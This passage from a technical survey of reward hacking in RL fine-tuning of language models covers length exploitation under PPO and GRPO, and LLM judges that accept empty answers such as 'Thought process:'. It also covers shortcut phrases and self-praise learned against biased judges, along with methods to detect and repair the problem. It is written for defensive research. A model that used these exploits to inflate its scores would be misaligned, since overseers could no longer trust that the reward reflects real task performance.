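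Suppose each model generates 100 responses, which are sorted into a short bin and a long bin. The starting model produces 80 short responses, with an average reward of 0, and 20 long ones, with an average of 1. The trained policy produces 20 short responses, averaging 0.1, and 80 long ones, averaging 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each bin the gain is only 0.1, so 14% of the total gain remains when length is held constant.

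| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bins | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain that remains | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the two models' response lengths hardly overlapped. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient to keep responses shorter, the share was still only 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less reward to gain by lengthening them.

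A low share means the reward rose mainly with length. The longer answers may still have been better, since they may have contained more useful information. One can check this by running the same test with the gold score. If the gold score does not rise with length, the policy is exploiting the reward model.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

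$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when the response has the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. LLM judges then compared each policy's responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts.

| Win rate over the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
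| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of 8 samples from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so the first two rows are effectively tied. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did not measurably outperform a formula that ignores the content.

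A preference for long answers among the judges may explain some of these results, but not all of them. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-8 samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty matters because repetitive padding is unlikely under the starting model, so a penalized policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

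The preference data favored longer responses much less strongly than the reward models did. Always choosing the longer response would match 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the training of the reward models, whose predictions stayed close to even on most pairs. When the predictions became confident, they mostly favored the longer response, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Measuring the correlation before RL starts takes little compute and gives early warning of the problem.

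Small models may be more prone to length exploitation. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested how well response length alone predicts the implicit reward in DPO, which is based on the log ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities for a response. Length explained far more of the variation for Pythia 1B than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and more at every size when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest feature first. The same scaling may not hold for PPO or GRPO, where the reward model and the policy are separate networks and can differ in size.

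### Why GRPO favours long wrong answers

The second cause is GRPO's division of each rollout's loss by its length $T_i$. Leaving out clipping and the KL term, and taking the importance ratios as 1, the gradient from one rollout is

$$\nabla J_i = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Each token therefore has the weight $\hat{A}_i / T_i$. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. With an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001. The standard policy gradient for expected reward does not divide by $T_i$.

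To see the effect on length, suppose the policy has gone wrong and its answer will fail whatever it does next. It chooses with equal probability between stopping at 100 tokens and rambling on to 1,000, and the advantage is −1 either way. The expected gradient on the logit for continuing (the raw score from which the model computes that choice's probability) is

$$0.5 \times (-0.001) \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times (-0.01) \times (-0.5) \;=\; +0.00225.$$

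The first term comes from rollouts that continue, the second from rollouts that stop. Because the penalty for stopping is ten times as strong per token, the policy learns to continue. Without the division, both weights are −1, so the two terms cancel and the update favors neither choice. With an advantage of +1, the sign flips and the policy learns to stop early.

These two pressures can offset each other. GRPO's advantages average to zero within a group, so if long and short answers to a question are equally likely to be correct, the expected advantage is zero at every length, and dividing it by length leaves it at zero. The bias appears when the text so far indicates whether the answer will be right. Wrong answers then tend to get longer and correct ones shorter, so the test needs separate length curves for correct and wrong answers, because the overall average can hide both changes.

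Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It replaces the divisor $T_i$ with a constant, such as the maximum response length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always or almost never solves. When one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 when half are correct, so the same deviation from the mean counts about twice as much.

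PPO users can have the same problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues inspected the PPO code of five open projects, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where the division is harmless because contexts have a fixed length.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares the original GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on competition mathematics with a verifier. Responses grew under both while the reward was rising, but they kept growing after it began to level off only under the original GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was about the same. A Llama 3.2 3B model with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result. Dr. GRPO removes both the length divisor and the standard deviation divisor,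 so the comparison cannot separate their effects, although only the length divisor depends directly on length.

### What later work found

Several later experiments fit the explanation, though none is a large test of it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method and found that training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on correct responses alone. *R²PO* (2026) measured answer lengths on 100 grade-school maths problems after 100 steps of GRPO. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens on average, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The increase is in the predicted direction, but a 5% change on only some of the 100 problems is weak evidence.

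*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on positive samples with training only on negative ones, then repeated the comparison with a loss corrected for length bias as a control. The performance trends stayed the same, so length bias can be real without changing which training method works better.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) disagree most directly, in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. They accept the derivation but argue that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of positive and negative samples roughly balance within a step. That agrees with the cancellation above, but only for average length, so length could still grow mainly in wrong answers, as Liu, Chen and colleagues observed. The dispute is therefore about the size of the effect in a given run, and plotting length separately for correct and wrong responses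 can settle it.

### When answers shrink

Liu, Yin and colleagues mainly studied the opposite failure, in which responses shrink during training. They compared GRPO with GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant that computes one importance ratio for a whole response and clips whole responses instead of single tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on scientific questions and changed only the loss between runs. Responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO.

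Their explanation uses the same division by length. GSPO's clipping removes many more tokens from the update, and with the wider upper clipping limit they used, it removes more negative samples than positive ones. Correct answers then dominate the gradient, and for these, dividing by length favours shorter responses. Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length to cancel the division.

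| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.2% |
| GRPO | 44.0% |
| GSPO, responses shrink | 43.6% |
| LUSPO | 45.6% |

It is not clear how much length collapse hurts GSPO's scores. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematical questions to the training data, GSPO's responses grew instead of shrinking, but its average score was still 43.6%. LUSPO also kept its lead of about 2 points in that run, so most of the lead probably does not come from preventing the collapse. LUSPO scored below GRPO on two of the six benchmarks in the table.

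On text-only mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.3% when trained with LUSPO and 37.3% with GSPO, with responses of 3,940 and 2,611 tokens respectively. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability, but Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers without losing accuracy, so length alone is a poor measure of ability.

Shrinking answers are a problem when held-out accuracy or the gold score falls with them, but they can also be a sign of progress. In one of Singhal and colleagues' runs on Stack, with a reward model trained on length-balanced data, response length fell from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred these responses to the longer ones from standard PPO 57% of the time. If accuracy falls on hard questions but not on easy ones, the policy may be skipping steps that only the hard questions need.

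### Truncated answers

Every run sets a maximum number of tokens per response. If a response reaches this cap before stating its answer, the verifier finds nothing to match and scores it as wrong, even if the reasoning was correct. Suppose a policy would solve 60% of problems with unlimited space, and the cap cuts off 20% of its responses, regardless of whether they would have been correct. Measured accuracy is then 48%. The 12-point drop is a measurement error, but the optimizer still penalizes the truncated responses, which makes the reasoning in them less likely.

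For this reason, the truncation rate (the share of rollouts that hit the cap) belongs in the log next to the average length. The average flattens as more responses reach the cap, so a run can appear stable while a growing share of its answers fail. It also helps to regenerate a sample of truncated responses with twice the cap. If many are then correct, the cap is too low, but if most are repetitive or incoherent, raising it would only make the bad responses longer.

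*DAPO* (2025), a report on training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for competition mathematics, tried two remedies. Overlong filtering leaves truncated responses out of the loss, so that they neither raise nor lower any token's probability. The other remedy, soft overlong punishment, adds a penalty that grows as a response approaches the cap:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |y| > L_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

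Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. *DAPO* used a cap $L_{\max}$ of 20,480 tokens and a penalty zone $L_{\text{cache}}$ of 4,096. A response of up to 16,384 tokens has no penalty, one of 18,432 loses 0.5, and one at the cap loses 1. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, while a wrong answer of any length scores at most −1.

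Small runs need smaller length-penalty settings. For their 7B image model, Liu, Yin and colleagues used a 4,096-token cap with a 512-token penalty zone, and limited the penalty to 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

A small length penalty can have a large effect in GRPO because dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales it. If four correct answers score 1, 1, 1 and 0.9 after the penalty, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. *DAPO* avoids this case by discarding groups in which every answer is correct. Runs that keep such groups can shorten correct answers more than the size of the penalty suggests. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the advantage proportional to the penalty.

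### Comparing the fixes

If the reward model causes the problem, the most direct fix is to change it. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. They added noise to the small model's inputs to obscure their meaning, so that the small model would learn crude features such as length. They trained the two models' combined output to predict human preferences, which reduced the pressure on the main model to rely on length. PPO then used only the main model.

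*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) fits a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. The fitted curve rises steeply for short responses, flattens for longer ones and sometimes dips for the longest. A penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token therefore corrects too little for short responses or too much for longer ones.

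Debiasing usually lowers the reward model's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer response and raises it on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. In Zhao and colleagues' test data, people preferred the longer response in 58% of pairs, so overall accuracy fell slightly. They argue that this small loss is a necessary consequence of removing a shortcut. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair shows both the loss and the gain.

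| Fix | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Balance preference pairs by length (Singhal and colleagues) | 7B, PPO. On Stack, 148 tokens instead of 257, and preferred to standard PPO 57% of the time | Reward model accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance; on RLCD the policy lost to standard PPO |
| Add pairs that prefer a poor answer on the right topic to a good answer to another prompt (Singhal and colleagues) | 7B, PPO. On WebGPT, 139 tokens instead of 230 at about equal quality; reward model accuracy held or rose | Longer and worse responses on RLCD |
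| Train a second model to absorb the bias (Shen and colleagues) | 7B, PPO. Responses grew 14% instead of 34%; human raters preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time | The correlation with length fell only partly; few human ratings |
| Fit and remove a curved bias (Zhao and colleagues) | 7B and 9B, DPO and best-of-8. Higher win rates after correcting for length | Slightly lower overall accuracy; no test with PPO or GRPO |
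| Subtract a length penalty from the learned reward (Singhal and colleagues) | 7B, PPO. On RLCD, 72 tokens instead of 94 | Lost to standard PPO on RLCD; training failed in the other two settings |
| Triple the KL coefficient (Singhal and colleagues) | 7B, PPO. On WebGPT, 120 tokens instead of 230 | Lost to standard PPO in all three settings |
| Divide the loss by a constant (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | 1.5B and 3B. Shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy | Changes the gradient's size, so the learning rate may need retuning |
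| Average the loss over all tokens in the group (*DAPO*) | 32B. One point more on the AIME 2024 competition, with steadier training | Long responses have more influence on each update |
| Leave truncated responses out of the loss (*DAPO*) | 32B. Six points more on AIME 2024 | No penalty for rambling up to the cap |
| Soft penalty near the cap (*DAPO*) | 32B. Three points more on AIME 2024 | Can shorten correct answers too much in GRPO |

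*DAPO* added its changes to one model one at a time, so each gain depends on the changes already in place. The model was also larger than those in most small-budget runs, and its responses were much longer. Filtering out truncated answers should help less in a run with a short length cap and few truncated answers.

The judges' preference for long answers may have biased Singhal and colleagues' comparisons against fixes that shortened responses. This bias would make the Stack result for balanced data more convincing, since those responses won despite being shorter. It would also make the losses under a length penalty or a stronger KL penalty harder to interpret. Some KL penalty is still useful. When Shen and colleagues removed the KL penalty entirely from a summarization run, the summaries became more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones from the penalized run.

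For GRPO with a verifier, changing the divisor is the natural first step, since it takes only a small code change and Liu, Chen and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. With a learned reward, it is better to first measure the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt. If the correlation is high, a new divisor will not help much, because longer responses will still get higher rewards.

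## Gaming reward models and LLM judges

A reward model or LLM judge can agree closely with people and still be easy to exploit. Its measured accuracy is an average over test responses, which usually come from the starting model or a similar one. RL then moves the policy towards responses that the scorer overrates by a wide margin, and the test set may contain almost none of these.

In GRPO, a rare judge error is enough to teach the policy an exploit. Suppose a judge adds a bonus to any response that contains a certain phrase, and one response in 100 contains it. On a test set, the judge scores the other 99 correctly. But when the phrase appears once in a group of eight otherwise equal responses, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, just as if it alone had solved the problem. Even a tiny bonus has this effect because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, as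 with a small length penalty. As the phrase becomes more common, it appears in more groups, so it spreads faster until most responses contain it.

### A judge that accepted two words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) came across this failure when one of their runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, a reference answer and the response, and output yes or no to indicate whether the answers matched.

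During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL to reference surged. On 5,000 other questions, the finished policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Nearly all its other responses were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct. The published plot shows length and KL but not reward, though the judge's acceptance rate suggests the reward ended high.

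The same judge agreed well with human graders on 500 ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Yet when Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave it only the words "Thought process:", it accepted them for 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset. A policy that solves 60% of its questions has an average reward of 0.6. If those two words alone average 0.9, the policy would increase its reward by dropping the solution.

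The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. If the starting model wrote exactly those two words once in a million responses, writing them 94% of the time would mean a KL of about 13 nats per response. At the run's coefficient of 0.01, that reduces the reward by 0.13 (before the run's reward normalization), which is less than the 0.3 gained in the example. Because the response is only a few tokens long, the KL per token would be very high.

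### CHERRL: a judge with a known bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which errors the judge has, so it is hard to tell when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which the main error is known. One judge scores each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and adds a bonus if it is present:

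$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The policy trains on $J_{\text{biased}}$, while $J_{\text{clean}}$ is logged separately as the gold reward. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO as the policy, and Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The training prompts came from VerInstruct (instructions with checkable constraints) or HealthBench (medical questions).

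Wang and colleagues tested four biases on each dataset. The lexical bias rewarded particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench. The others rewarded a fixed three-part format, a warm closing tone, and self-praise in the response.

To date the start of hacking, they combined two signals. The reward gap $G(t)$ is the average of $J_{\text{biased}} - J_{\text{clean}}$ over the responses at step $t$. Shortcut prevalence $M(t)$ is the percentage of high-scoring responses (at least 0.99 on the biased score) that contain the shortcut according to a fixed text pattern. They averaged both signals over five steps and took the first step at which both passed their thresholds:

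$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : G(t) \ge g \ \text{ and } \ M(t) \ge m\}.$$

They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds, with $g$ at 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and $m$ at 15, 20, 25 or 30%. They used the most common onset as the reference, and the earliest and latest onsets as the range around it.

| Setting | Onset (range) | Score on the domain's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, before RL | – | 31.7 |
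| VerInstruct, no bias | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, tone | none | – |
| HealthBench, before RL | – | 42.8 |
| HealthBench, no bias | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
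| HealthBench, format | none | – |

The benchmark for the VerInstruct models is IFBench, a separate test of instruction following. All six hacked policies did worse on their own domain than the policy trained without a bias, and four did worse than the starting model. The other two, the HealthBench policies with lexical or tone bias, scored slightly above the starting model, so they had learned something useful along with the shortcut.

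General benchmarks could miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of responses, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward the same patterns.

The onset rule has two weaknesses. First, both of its signals measure how common the shortcut is. Each response's gap is either 0 or $\alpha$, so $G(t)$ is $\alpha$ times the share of responses that got the bonus, and a $G(t)$ of 0.10 means 20% of them did. Second, neither signal shows whether the clean reward has stopped rising, so the rule detects when reward hacking spreads, which can happen before overoptimization.

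The high-scoring group is also biased towards the shortcut. A response that gets the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter the group, while one without it needs 0.99. This makes the signal sensitive, but the shortcut can appear in 30% of top responses and still be much rarer overall.

### Why some biases are found early

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets by how often the shortcut occurs in responses that succeed at the task. They measure this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio:

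$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_s/(1-p_s)}{p_f/(1-p_f)},$$

where $p_s$ is the share of successful responses that contain the shortcut and $p_f$ the share of failed ones. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut tends to accompany success, so that rewarding success also makes the shortcut more common.

In order of odds ratio, from 0.53 to 1.09, the six onsets are 478, 460, 301, 91, 68 and 116. The rank correlation is −0.83, but a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 6% of the time if the order were random. The runs also aren't independent, since the two with the latest onsets share the self-praise bias. Without those two, the correlation across the other four runs is −0.4.

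A further test in the same work mostly contradicts the explanation. Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for two settings, VerInstruct format and HealthBench lexical, and computed the odds ratio over the first 30 and the first 60 steps. Format always had the later onset, so under this explanation it should always have had the lower ratio, but it had the higher one in five of the six comparisons. Their paper nevertheless describes the relationship as holding at every $\alpha$.

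How often the starting model produces the shortcut may matter more, and the odds ratio doesn't measure that. A phrase that appears in 10% of successful responses and 5% of failed ones has an odds ratio of about 2, as does one that appears in 0.2% and 0.1%. The policy will sample the second phrase about 50 times less often, and GRPO cannot reinforce a phrase the policy never samples. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain the two settings in which no hacking appeared.

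Their second explanation concerns how fast a shortcut spreads once the policy has found it. In five of the six runs, the shortcut's prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The exception was format on VerInstruct, where prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each pattern, it produced the lexical pattern in 100% of 300 trials, tone in 99%, self-praise in 95% and format in 66%.

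A harder pattern may spread more slowly, but the only evidence is one slow run and one low success rate. Prevalence in that run was still only 30% at step 311, well below the 66% the model could produce on request, so inability alone can't explain the slow spread. Forcing every answer into three parts may also break other constraints in a VerInstruct prompt, which would lower the clean score and also slow the spread. Testing formats at several levels of difficulty would help separate these explanations.

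The six runs show that a 4-billion-parameter policy can find a variety of shortcuts within 500 steps, that the onset can vary sevenfold under the same algorithm, and that self-praise came late on both datasets. They don't provide a general rule for predicting onset. Each setting has only one reported run, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the random seed. Repeating the whole study would take a lot of compute, since the training experiments took about 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs.

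### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, an LLM with tools for reading samples, running Python and recording hypotheses. For each step, it had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and training scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. It usually compared early and late responses, picked a suspicious pattern, measured how common that pattern was at several steps, and then narrowed down where its frequency began to rise.

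| Detector | Total error over six runs, in steps | Error outside the reference ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor of reasoning traces | 217, on three runs | 172 | 3 |

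Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the same logs. With the same underlying model, the specialized agent had a smaller error (120 steps compared with 198), so its procedure helped. Of those 120 steps, 82 came from the VerInstruct format run, where the onset was gradual and the estimate still fell inside the reference range. The fixed monitor judged each of 16 steps separately, using three examples per step. It missed the habit of ending with "feel free to ask", which looks harmless in a single response.

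The agent cost about $0.05 per run, so it is cheap enough to try. But all six test runs had been hacked, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. An agent told to look for hacking may well find a suspicious phrase in a healthy run. The agent's explanations were also less reliable than its dates. On the HealthBench lexical run, it labelled the problem "length inflation" but cited the "feel free" pattern as evidence.

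Searching the middle of the run is essential. In a development run, a different model compared only the first and last checkpoints. It detected the overuse of "empower" but put the onset at step 631 instead of step 116.

### Checking a run with an unknown bias

When no clean score is available, a second judge is the nearest substitute. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward in one pair of runs and gpt-oss-120b in the other. Every 25 iterations, three stronger models from different developers rescored 300 held-out responses, and their scores were never used in the reward.

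At each checkpoint, the training judge credited some criteria that it had not credited at the previous one. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three outside judges rejected, weighted by importance, rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

The rise could occur even if the policy is learning nothing new. When a policy stops improving, many new credits come from random variation between samples, and a lenient judge will get many of those wrong. The external HealthBench score helps to interpret the rise. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong judge it was still rising at the end.

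A second judge that uses the same rubric will miss faults in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger training judge, rubric-based judges preferred the trained policy while judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers and judges, reports that the judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had gained mainly on completeness and lost on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. It is therefore also worth asking the second judge, without the rubric, whether the starting model's response or the current policy's is better.

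The following routine covers both kinds of fault and fits a small run.

1. Before training, give the scorer some empty responses: a blank, a colon, "Solution", "Thought process:". If it accepts more than a few percent, repair it first.
2. Run the usual gold check on held-out prompts every 25 steps, with a judge from another model family as the gold scorer, and plot the gap between its scores and the training judge's.
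3. Read the 20 highest-scoring responses next to 20 from the start of the run. Look at the endings in particular, since self-praise and stock closings tend to collect there.
4. Count every sequence of two to five words and list those whose share of responses has risen most since the start. In a batch of 512, a phrase that has gone from 1% to 15% is far outside sampling error, which is about 1.6 percentage points.
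5. For a suspicious phrase, check the checkpoints in between to find where it began to rise, as CHERRL's agent did.
6. Delete the phrase from some high-scoring responses and score them again. If the training judge's score falls and the second judge's does not, the training judge is rewarding the phrase itself.

The last step matters because repeated phrases are often harmless. A policy may learn to write "Therefore, the answer is" before every answer because the prompt asks for it. Phrase counts also miss hacks that have no fixed wording. In the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common single error, at 33% of wrong credits, was crediting a response that contained only one of the two things a criterion required. Finding such cases requires reading the responses against the rubric.

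If a second judge is too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a measure that uses only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample ten responses per question, and compute how likely the policy finds the same text with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big] \text{ per token}.$$

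This is normally negative, and it rises towards zero as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without being shown the rubric. Within each of the four runs, its correlation with the outside judges' score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. This is precise enough to choose which part of a run to inspect more closely, but not to choose a final checkpoint. A faulty rubric would make it misleading too.

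### Ensembles of reward models

The first widely tested fix was to train several reward models. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. The last two are conservative because they lower the reward when the models disagree.

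Suppose a response that exploits one faulty reward model in an ensemble of five gets scores of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while a sound response gets 0.5 from all five models. Averaging the scores ranks the exploit higher, at 0.6 to 0.5. The sound response ranks higher if we take the minimum score, at 0.5 to 0, or if we subtract a variance penalty from the mean. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty lowers the exploit's score to 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12 and leaves the sound response at 0.5.

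The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, reward models that mostly had 44 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong, ensembles improved the final gold score of best-of-n sampling by up to about 75%. Under PPO, the conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably lower the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score.

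Ensembles help only when the models make different mistakes. Five models that share a pretrained base and training data may all overrate the same phrase, so their scores agree and no penalty applies. According to the title of a 2024 study that Wang and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Memory is also a limit, because five 7-billion-parameter models take about 70 GB in 16-bit precision.

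### Repairing the scorer

Later work has mostly tried to correct particular errors in one scorer. To correct the judge that accepted two words, Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. They then tested many judges with ten empty responses on five datasets.

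| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary grading data | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the 20,000 openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary grading data. The added openings removed most of the remaining failures and barely changed agreement with people. However, the test covers ten fixed responses, and a policy can keep searching for others. The same researchers searched for phrases similar to the known ones and found new phrases that GPT-4o accepted for up to half of the questions on one dataset.

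The table also shows that a bigger judge is not necessarily safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. The effect of removing the question from the judge's prompt fits this explanation. For Qwen2.5-72B, acceptance of empty responses fell from 88% to 0% on grade-school maths and from 79% to 3% on harder maths, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning, where a judge often needs the question. For mathematics, this is the easiest fix available. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes is riskier because it raised the 7B model's average from 12.6% to 40.4%.

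With rubrics, a more accurate judge is the fix best supported by actual RL runs. Measured against the outside judges, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. In training, the weaker judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had nearly the same error rates as the 120b model, at 5.0% and 5.7%, so it is a sensible candidate for a small budget, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not use it in their main training runs.

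The rubric may also need repair. *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison in which policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one. It also reports that a checklist judge trained better policies than specialized reward models that were more accurate on a standard benchmark, so benchmark accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a scorer.

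For reward models that output a number, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the final layer without any retraining. Such a model computes its score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is its internal summary of the prompt and response and $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. They collect pairs in which the model prefers a hacked response to a good one, and average the difference in $h$ for each type of hack. They then subtract the part of $w$ that lies along these directions:

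$$w' = w - s\,P w,$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions and $s$ sets the strength of the edit. They tried this on eight reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. On held-out pairs of the targeted types, the results by model average to a 62% preference for the good response before the edit and 86% after it, compared with about 70% for the better of two fine-tuning baselines. (Their introduction gives a somewhat smaller gain, of 21.1 points.) Performance on the other types of hack hardly changed on average.

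This could be a quick repair once a routine check has found a few dozen examples of a hack. But it has not been shown to replace ensembles. It was compared with fine-tuning on fixed pairs of responses, whereas the ensembles were tested against a policy that was optimizing against them. The two methods could also be combined by editing each member of an ensemble.

After a scorer is repaired, restarting from a checkpoint saved before the hacking began is usually better than continuing from the latest one. In the run that ended in "Thought Process:", nearly every response was empty. A repaired judge would give almost all of them zero, leaving the policy with almost nothing to learn from.

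## Gaming verifiers and composite rewards

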